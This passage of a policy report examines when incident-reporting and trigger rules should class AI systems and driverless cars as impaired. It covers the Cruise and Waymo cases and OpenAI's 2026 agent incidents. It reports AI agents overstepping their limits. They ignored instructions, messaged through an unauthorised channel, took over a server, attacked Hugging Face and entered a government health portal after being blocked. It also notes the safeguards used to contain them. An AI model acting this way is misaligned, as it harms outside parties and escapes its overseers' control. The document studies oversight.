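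Raju and Ravindran (2025), in *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, propose mandatory incident reporting for high-risk public systems, run by an independent ombudsman. Under their proposal, sector regulators could impose fines or shut a system down, depending on how serious the incident was.

A trigger rule for impaired systems worsens this conflict. A company that expects one candid report to take its product off the market has a strong reason to withhold it, even if the law protects the company from fines. A regulator could reduce the problem by responding to a first report with mild measures, such as extra testing, and by penalising companies that conceal faults. It could not remove the problem without giving up the power to restrict unsafe systems.

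### Ten incidents against eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules for escalating incidents catch the ones they should. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and established schemes in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. They reduced these to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
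2. No legal exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. The incident belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation even without harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of control by the developer.
4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones within a set period, in which case the assessor judges them together.
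5. The harm fits a recognised category and is at least level 4 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss has exposed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

Each incident receives one of three results. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate their response, "alert" means they should share information or support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. These results apply to incidents rather than systems, so a discarded incident may still have come from a system that is unsafe to use.

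The researchers then applied the criteria to ten incidents. For each, they asked whether it would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Met the criterion for immediate escalation |
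| Users create sexualised images of real people with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots | Escalate | Severe once grouped |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |
| Network of websites plants Russian disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | A pattern of irreversible harm across borders |
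| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert | Researchers got in within three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens |
| Coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Nobody identified the operator or the model |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
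| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later attacks a school | Discard | AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause |

The criteria worked best for the espionage case, which had a clear start, serious consequences and an identifiable role for AI. The other four escalations relied at least partly on the fourth criterion, which groups related events. An assessor who looked at only one Grok image or one distressing conversation would have found nothing severe enough to escalate.

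The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the criteria. Help with chemical weapons qualifies for immediate escalation, but the assessor must first establish that AI played a role. The investigators had not confirmed that it did, and the accused already knew some toxicology. A trigger designed to work before harm occurs can therefore still be slow, because someone has to prove causation first.

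#### How far to trust the results

The two cases that grouping affected most are also the least certain. Gomez and colleagues report that grouping raised the Grok images and the psychological harm to level 4, but that neither case reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to add these scores up. Another team that followed the scale literally might have left both cases below the threshold.

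The study is also small. The researchers chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, and they both wrote the criteria and judged the results. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The sample has no comparison set of harmless events, so it cannot show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently, and they recommend exercises with outside participants.

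The researchers applied their own criteria to the ten incidents, so the results do not measure how well existing laws perform. They reached their conclusions about the EU AI Act and SB 53 by comparing those criteria with the legal texts as they stood in April 2026. The comparison is still useful because it identifies features of the laws that anyone can check.

### Why existing rules miss incidents

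Gomez and colleagues describe four design patterns that lead to missed incidents. All four matter for deciding when a system is impaired, because whoever makes that decision cannot act on a fault they never learn about.

#### Waiting for confirmed harm

Suppose a chatbot gives someone workable instructions for a nerve agent. As in the medicine example, the developer can see the answer but not what the person does with it. If the law requires a report only once harm is confirmed, the duty may not begin until an attack has happened and someone has connected it to the conversation.

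The researchers would drop the requirement of harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the dangerous event and its result. International health rules have worked this way for years. A country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

The comparison with smallpox has limits. A laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox, and every case is dangerous. Most people who ask a chatbot about poisons probably have no plan to use them, so the second condition will often be hard to establish. The rule works better if it covers what the model did, because the developer can verify that its model gave usable instructions even if it doesn't know what the user intended.

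#### Judging every event alone

The Grok case shows how individual harms add up. Gomez and colleagues cite a report by AI Forensics, a research organisation, that users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. At that rate, users would pass a million images in just over six days. One such image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues put the total harm at level 4 or 5.

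SB 53 has no provision for adding such events together, since its threshold for catastrophe refers to a single incident. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), however, requires banks and other financial companies to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. If a payment system fails for ten minutes every day, those failures can count as one serious incident, even though none is serious on its own.

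Gomez and colleagues propose treating AI incidents as a single case if they share a root cause and fall within a set time window. They propose three kinds of root cause, each with its own window. A *technical* cause could be a software fault, a *capability* cause could be a model's ability to undress people in photographs, and a *contextual* cause could be use by people in a mental health crisis.

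Grouping also changes the medicine example, because all five answers in that log came from the same confusion of pounds and kilograms. An assessor could judge them as one fault that had put five children at risk, without needing 90 days of incidents. Somebody would first have to find the common cause, which may take longer than recording the dates.

A root cause also has to be defined narrowly, as something engineers can test and repair, such as "the model reads pounds as kilograms." A definition as broad as "the model sometimes gives wrong medical advice" would group thousands of unrelated mistakes and soon make any popular assistant look dangerous.

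Grouping is harder when several companies are involved. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in the twenty jurisdictions they studied that requires anyone to combine reports from different AI providers. If three companies' chatbots share a fault, each company can file an accurate report, but there may be no authority responsible for noticing the connection.

#### Thresholds that nobody can apply

Some legal thresholds are too vague to test. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. To monitor for these, a company would have to list the relevant laws, work out what would violate each one, and find signs of those violations in its own data. "Serious harm to a person's health" is a more familiar threshold, but developers have no agreed way to measure it from chat logs.

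California's threshold for catastrophe, by contrast, is clear but very high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would be serious for those users but fall far below both limits.

DORA's thresholds lie between these extremes. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption for more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and costs above €100,000. A bank can find most of these figures in its own records, which show, for example, who could not make a payment. Such a list would be harder to write for chatbots, because chat logs do not show which users went on to harm themselves.

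#### Harm without a start or an end

Most incident rules are written for events that happen on a particular day. Gomez and colleagues use the term *standing conditions* for harms that have no specific date and continue at a low level across a large population, such as psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual loss of reliable information.

They rely on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. In their summary, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's announcement used 0.07% only for possible signs of psychosis or mania and gave a separate figure of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent. The corrected total is larger, and the error shows how easily people can misread a figure when companies and researchers lack common categories.

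Any group of several hundred million people includes many who are seriously ill, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it, so these numbers do not mean that ChatGPT harmed 500,000 people a week. It is often impossible to tell whether a particular person would have been just as ill without the conversations, so a rule that requires a causal link in each case will miss this kind of harm. If the rule instead counted every troubled user, it would apply permanently.

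Anthropic's research raises the same difficulty. Of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude model, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their judgement. That is still up to 1,500 conversations, and the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The growth is more informative than the number because it suggests that the model or its use had changed.

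### Monitoring against a tolerance

For standing conditions, the researchers propose *tolerance-based monitoring*. A company measures the usual rate of a harm, sets a limit on how far it may rise, and escalates when the rate exceeds that limit. Banks already monitor fraud this way. They expect some fraud every month, so they react to an unusual increase rather than to each stolen card. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

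Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users and its classifier, a program that sorts conversations, flags 0.07% of them as showing signs of a crisis. That is 7,000 people. The company sets its tolerance at 0.08%. The next month could go in two ways:

| | Weekly users | Share flagged | People flagged | Tolerance exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot becomes more popular | 13 million | 0.07% | 9,100 | No |
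| An update makes it encourage delusions | 10 million | 0.091% | 9,100 | Yes |

The tolerance distinguishes the two months because it accounts for exposure, whereas a rule based on the number of people would treat them the same. The tolerance also requires no proof that the chatbot harmed any particular user.

An average can still hide a serious change in one group. Suppose teenagers make up 5% of users and their rate doubles to 0.14% while everyone else's stays the same. The overall rate rises only to 0.0735%, well within the tolerance. Gomez and colleagues therefore include changes in the distribution of harm among their proposed triggers. They also argue that severity scales should take account of vulnerable groups. Some developers already estimate users' ages and mental health risks, but they do not use these estimates when rating an incident's severity.

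#### The data it needs

Tolerance-based monitoring depends on data that hardly anyone outside the largest AI companies has. Gomez and colleagues propose three steps, which have to come in order. First, companies need common definitions of each harm. OpenAI's category for signs of psychosis and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap, but nobody can add or compare the figures for them. Second, companies need to measure these harms continuously, whereas their published figures so far are single snapshots. The third step is to set a sensible tolerance.

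In banking, too, tolerances became practical only after international rules on operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, errors and system failures, established common categories of events that banks could report consistently. For AI, a reliable baseline will probably require data from several developers over a long period, because public records contain too few incidents to show a trend.

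Until then, each developer effectively chooses its own baseline. This is a serious weakness because the developer sees most of the warning signs and has the least reason to report them. Gomez and colleagues call this *detection asymmetry* and consider it a reason to make reporting mandatory.

#### Baselines that hide a fault

Slow deterioration can also go undetected. Suppose the company allows a rise of 10% over the previous quarter, and the rate of harm grows by 5% every quarter. The chatbot never exceeds the tolerance, but after three years the rate is 80% higher. A fixed baseline would catch this, and so would a ceiling that applies to every system. The ceiling is harder to agree on because somebody has to say openly how much harm is acceptable.

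A breach of the tolerance also doesn't show why the rate rose. The cause may be an update, in which case the system may well be impaired. But the company may instead have entered a country with fewer doctors, or engineers may have made the classifier more sensitive, which would raise the rate even though nothing had happened to the users. A breach is therefore a good reason to start an investigation with a deadline, and perhaps to reverse the latest update in the meantime. A regulator would normally need evidence of what had gone wrong before withdrawing the system.

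## Driverless cars: the Cruise suspension and the Waymo recall

American authorities already have the power to take driverless cars off the road. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In December 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 cars because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The incidents caused no collisions, and Waymo kept its cars in service.

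### Unreasonable risk and safety defects

A company needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or operate driverless cars on the state's public roads. The rule on testing permits, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.42*, allows the DMV to suspend a permit if anything the company does or fails to do makes its testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". The DMV normally gives 15 days' written notice, but it must suspend the permit immediately if public safety requires it. The notice period delays the suspension after the DMV has found a reason to act, and the fault itself need not have lasted 15 days.

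A separate deployment permit covers service to the public. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* lists grounds for suspending this permit immediately, including misrepresenting safety information, an open federal recall of the driving technology, and a DMV finding that the cars' performance makes them unsafe.

None of these grounds requires an injury, a second incident or a minimum period. The DMV also sets the standard of evidence, since California's regulations do not define "unreasonable risk", as Inside Global Tech points out. The wording above predates the comprehensive update that the California DMV announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

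Federal law differs in that the manufacturer decides first. It must recall its vehicles once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. This duty has no waiting period either. If the manufacturer does not act, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall.

### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current rules are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect on 16 June 2025. According to a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register, companies must report the most severe crashes, such as fatal ones, within five days and less severe crashes monthly.

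A company must report a less severe crash with property damage if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car struck something rather than being struck. The report is due on the 15th of the month after the company learns of the crash. If a robotaxi dents a parked van on 10 March and the company learns of it that day, the report is due on 15 April.

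These rules do not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) therefore asked Waymo for video of incidents that the company did not have to report under the order.

Crashes are a poor guide to faults. The Waymo cars that illegally passed school buses injured no one, and a car that injures someone may still have performed well. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that on 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, but if it is right, the car performed well.

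### Cruise: one crash and an incomplete account

The California DMV's suspension order (2023) describes the crash. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the rest of the footage, which arrived on 13 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reports that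 Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the agency the full video.

*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) gives four legal grounds for the suspension, based on two kinds of evidence that have different implications for the cars.

The crash revealed a problem with the driving system, which had made a manoeuvre that might be sensible after a minor collision but was dangerous with a person underneath the car. The DMV concluded that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. It applied this conclusion to Cruise's test cars as well, although the car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit. One crash was enough for a suspension because the DMV had reason to think other Cruise cars would behave the same way.

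If the DMV's account is correct, the incomplete disclosure showed that the DMV could not rely on Cruise to tell it what had happened, but it was not evidence about how the cars drove. According to the order, the omission made it harder for the DMV to evaluate the cars' safety effectively and in time.

These problems also need different remedies. New software could stop a car from dragging someone, but it would not make the company's reports more reliable. The DMV's order does not state whether it would have suspended Cruise for the crash alone, so the case cannot establish how much evidence of unsafe driving is enough by itself to justify a suspension.

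The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full footage. If it had seen that footage on 3 October and taken the same 11 days, the suspension would have come on 14 October. The word "immediately" in the rules means a suspension takes effect at once, but it sets no deadline for the DMV to decide on one. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank had the same weakness.

A rule that waited for recurrence would have worked badly here. Pedestrians rarely end up under robotaxis, so a 90-day count of incidents with no gap of more than 30 days might never have applied. Any further evidence would also have required another person to face the same danger.

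Before the October suspension, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars and a fire truck collided, according to InsideEVs. The suspension was stricter but still allowed testing with a safety driver. It had no fixed end date. Cruise could apply to have its permits reinstated once it had met the DMV's requirements, so its return to service depended on evidence of repair.

### Waymo: how the cars came to pass school buses

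Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and wait while children get on or off. Waymo's cars often stopped correctly and then drove on too soon.

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed the software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

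Federal documents, the school district's letter and press reports give the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first case Waymo later links to the fault |
| 22 September | A Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the news media report it |
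| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 November | The rollout begins, and Waymo assures the Austin school district that it has updated its software |
| 17 November | The rollout ends |
| 20 November | The Austin district reports 19 illegal passes and demands a halt during school travel hours |
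| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will halt the cars or file a recall |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another Austin school bus |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars are involved in two more incidents in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the recall fixed the problem |

Waymo's report does not say whether the two events on 22 September are the same one.

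Waymo had updated every affected car two weeks before it decided on a recall, so the recall led to no further repairs. It put the defect on the public record, which gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check later. The order of events may also have mattered in California, where an open recall is a ground for suspending the affected cars. A company that finishes the repair before it files the recall can argue that no recall is open.

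### Which evidence was enough

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a single incident, described in one news media report, as the reason for opening the investigation.

The Atlanta incident alone would have been weaker grounds for declaring the software defective. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that, according to Waymo, the bus was blocking a driveway that its car was leaving, and the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. The bus's unusual position could have explained the error, but investigators needed the car's data to judge whether it did.

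By 30 October at the latest, Waymo had much better evidence. Its engineers had traced the behaviour to a particular part of the software and developed a change to correct it. This is close to the evidence-based standard in the medicine example. The table compares 30 October with the date of Waymo's decision and the 90-day rule from the same example.

| Basis for reclassification | Date | Days after 22 September |
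|---|---|---|
| Engineers have identified the cause | 30 October at the latest | 38 |
| Waymo decides on a recall | 2 December | 71 |
| Passes have recurred for 90 days | 21 December | 90 |

The last row assumes that no two consecutive passes were more than 30 days apart, which is likely because the Austin district counted an average of 1.5 a week.

Repeated incidents did help at first. Waymo says its engineers identified the fault while analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. They could compare several incidents, whereas a single one might have looked like a mistake about one awkwardly parked bus. After 30 October, however, Waymo did not need more incidents to learn what was wrong.

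The violations continued during the rollout. The Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports five violations after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. In one, a car drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Refusing was defensible once Waymo had finished rolling out the fix, because a halt would have denied passengers the service for more than eight hours a day to prevent a fault that Waymo believed it had repaired. It was less defensible between 30 October and 17 November, when Waymo knew that some cars still had the faulty software.

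Waymo has since restricted its cars before a repair was ready. In a recall involving construction zones, it limited freeway driving until it could find and address the causes (NHTSA, 2026). In another, involving cars that might drive into floodwater, it tightened weather-related limits while still developing a fix (NHTSA, 2026). A company can therefore class a system as impaired in one setting and keep using it elsewhere.

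Outside pressure may also have influenced the timing of the recall. In an email on 24 November, Topka (2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) asked on behalf of NHTSA whether Waymo planned to file a recall for its software fix. Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one. According to the recall report, which does not mention the email, the board reviewed information about the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

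### Whether millions of miles excuse a few violations

According to NHTSA's October document, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, Austin's 19 violations over 13 weeks amount to roughly one for every 1.4 million miles driven by the whole fleet. A fleet of that size will produce some alarming videos even if it is safer than human drivers.

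Waymo made this argument itself. It told CBS News that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). It also claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

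This is a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, because some passengers would then travel in cars with human drivers. It does not show that Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around school buses. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the raw totals are not comparable, and most miles involve no school bus. NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is a more useful number.

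A repeatable violation is evidence of a fault, however many miles the cars have driven. If the same software will drive past the next bus in the same circumstances, millions of miles on other roads do not make that decision safe. Waymo estimated in its recall report that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Because the cars share software, one car's violation can reveal a fault in thousands of them, whereas a human driver's violation reveals little about other drivers.

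NHTSA cited the fleet's high mileage to support its investigation, reasoning that similar incidents had very likely happened already. When a fleet is large, one filmed incident can mean that many others were not recorded.

This reply holds only if investigators establish that the violation is repeatable, because a sensor failure that happens only once is weak evidence about the fleet. How severe the response should be also depends on how often the fault occurs and how much harm it could do. For the school-bus fault, a temporary restriction on the affected cars would have been easier to justify than a ban on the entire service.

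### Passes after the fix

The Austin district wrote on 20 November that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", but the five violations it cited do not prove this. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, all 19 violations happened by 14 November, three days before the rollout of the updates ended. Some of the five may therefore have involved cars that had not yet received the fix.

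The violation on 1 December is stronger evidence because every affected car had the new software by then. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so five occurred in the two months after 14 November, or about 0.6 a week. The rate had fallen by more than half, although school holidays account for some of the drop.

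The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and issues safety recommendations, examined one of the later cases. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

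Whether this was the old fault depends on whether the fault is defined by its cause or by what the car did. In its recall, Waymo described a specific cause: the software gave too much weight to clearing the way for the bus. A wrong answer from a human assistant is a different cause. In its information request, NHTSA defined the problem by the car's behavior, which covered any pass with the stop arm extended. It also defined the system to include related equipment and software outside the car.

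NHTSA's definition is better for deciding whether the service is safe, because a child crossing the road faces the same danger in both cases. Engineers need the narrower definition to repair the software. A company that uses the narrower definition for both purposes can correctly report that it has repaired a fault while its cars continue to pass stopped school buses.

Earlier signs suggested that the recall might not cover every cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not among them. Blad also reports that Atlanta schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, three months before the software release Waymo blamed. Without the date and cause of each violation, it is impossible to say whether the older software had a similar problem.

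NHTSA announced its recall query on 9 November 2026, 343 days after the violation on 1 December. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA is using it to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after November 2025. In the Austin figures to mid-January, most occurred by the end of November, so NHTSA must have counted later incidents, incidents elsewhere, or both.

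NHTSA had not ignored the problem, since its original investigation had been open since October 2025. But no rule required it to review the fix after the first new violation. A rule could have set a short deadline for that review, because a violation by a repaired car is evidence about both the car and the repair. The company would then have had to explain the new violation before it could continue to describe the fault as fixed.

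Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation also leads to a citation only if somebody records it. To count those months as a successful probation period, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and what the cars did each time.

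## OpenAI's agents in 2026: when each rule would have applied

The Austin school district could count Waymo's violations because they happened on public roads, but fewer people see what software agents do. In June 2026, an agent built by OpenAI got into files on an Australian government server, and nobody noticed for almost eight weeks. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

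OpenAI never meant to release most of the models involved, so classing one of them as impaired would have meant stopping the company's own staff from running it, rather than withdrawing a product.

### What happened and when OpenAI knew

The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The dates for the Australian case come largely from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

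| Event | Event date | Awareness date | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal model for long tasks ignores limits several times | Not published | Not published | 20 July | OpenAI pauses access, adds safeguards and restores limited access |
| Agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | About 26 May | August | None reported |
| An agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the agency, 24 September to the public | OpenAI emails the agency and later apologises |
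| Agents take control of an internal software server | 26 June | 27 June, more fully on 5 July | August | OpenAI lets the test continue, takes the server offline on 5 July and resumes testing on 7 July |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI blocks the test on 20 July and stops all training and use of the main model on 25 July |
| Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | August | OpenAI starts stopping the test the same day |
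| GPT-6.1 Astra fails safety requirements in internal tests | Not published | Not published | Late September | OpenAI shelves the release |

The model in the top row could work alone for very long periods. In one example from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff told the model to post its results only in an internal chat channel, but it also published them on a public website. After several incidents, OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that can halt a session.

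Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the old situations with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is better evidence of repair than a period without incidents while the model was switched off. But the set of replays was small, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same failures.

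The Hugging Face attack began during a test of how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, which reached some of Hugging Face's private data.

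Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers might be its agents until 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They could examine only events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the earlier dates rest on OpenAI's account. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, though it may have missed others.

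### Three rules on the same dates

OpenAI could have committed in advance to a rule classing its agents as impaired after one known incident, after three known incidents that appeared related, or after incidents had recurred for 90 days. When the rule would have applied depends on which one OpenAI chose and on whether unauthorised acts inside its own systems count as incidents.

| Rule | Acts inside OpenAI count | Only breaches of outside systems count |
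|---|---|---|
| One known incident | About 26 May | 20 July |
| Three known, related incidents | 5 July | Mid-August |
| 90 days of recurrence, counted from the event | 24 August | 16 September |
| 90 days of recurrence, counted from awareness | 24 August | 18 October |

If internal acts count, a rule based on one incident would have applied about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. By then, an internal team had seen an agent use the unauthorised channel and reach the internet. If only outside breaches count, the same rule would have applied a week after the attack ended.

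An early stop might also have changed the model. OpenAI trained the main model during the weeks when agents had unintended access to the internet and to one another. In one of the training runs behind that model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the behaviour, so a late classification can make the fault worse.

The 5 July date depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the alerts of 27 June and 5 July were separate incidents, although both concerned the same continuing break-in. If they were counted as one, there would have been only two incidents before the attack, and a rule requiring three would have applied only after the alert on 19 July. The second is that the team that saw the May incident told the people handling the later ones. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response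 did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages in early July.

In the bottom two rows, the dates in the right-hand column run from the Medicare access on 18 June or from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. New evidence can change the recorded start of a fault long after the fault has ended, and even 18 June may be too late. OpenAI's investigation later found that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, so an investigator could move the September date back to 24 August.

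All the 90-day results are also the earliest possible dates, because they assume that incidents kept recurring. OpenAI had stopped the main model by 25 July, 53 days before 16 September. Under the rule in the medicine example, a gap of more than 30 days would restart the count, so a successful shutdown could prevent the time-based trigger from ever applying. That would be harmless if the company had already classed the model as impaired on other evidence, but dangerous if a company could reset the count by pausing the model for 31 days and then restarting it.

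#### The repair of 5 July

On 5 July, before the attack, OpenAI took the compromised server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. It then rebuilt the server, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a weakness the repair had not fixed.

OpenAI had repaired the server, but the agents still looked for ways around their limits. OpenAI had defined the fault too narrowly, as Waymo had in its recall. If OpenAI had classed the agents as impaired on 5 July, it would have had to do more than rebuild the server before letting them run again.

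### The Medicare access and late awareness

Australia's Medicare statistics portal publishes figures on health spending. OpenAI asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent got into non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the access.

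No trigger rule can act on an incident that nobody has noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. If OpenAI had known of no other incidents, a rule that applies on the first known incident would have applied up to 55 days after the access.

The delay affects a 90-day rule differently depending on where the count starts:

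- Counted from the event on 18 June, the 90 days end on 16 September. The 55 days before discovery are already part of the count.
- Counted from the discovery on 12 August, they end on 10 November. The rule adds the whole 55-day delay to its own waiting period.

Counting from the event is therefore safer, provided the rule applies immediately when a company discovers an incident more than 90 days old. But this only limits the damage, and searching for unreported incidents is more useful.

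OpenAI began its search because of the Hugging Face attack, and it recorded the Medicare incident about three weeks after discovering its role in that attack. If it had begun after the security alert on 5 July and worked at the same pace, it might have found the access by the end of July. A trigger rule could require this kind of search whenever a company classes a system as impaired, because investigators can often use the evidence that exposed one incident to decide what to look for in old records.

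#### From discovery to disclosure

OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The 84-day figure combines an American date for the access with an Australian date for the email, and the gap was 83 days within either time zone. A 15-day reporting deadline like the EU's, counted from 12 August, would have ended on 27 August.

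Staff at the agency saw the email on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age. Each organisation therefore learned of it on a different date, so a rule that starts counting when "the authorities" know would have to specify which official must know.

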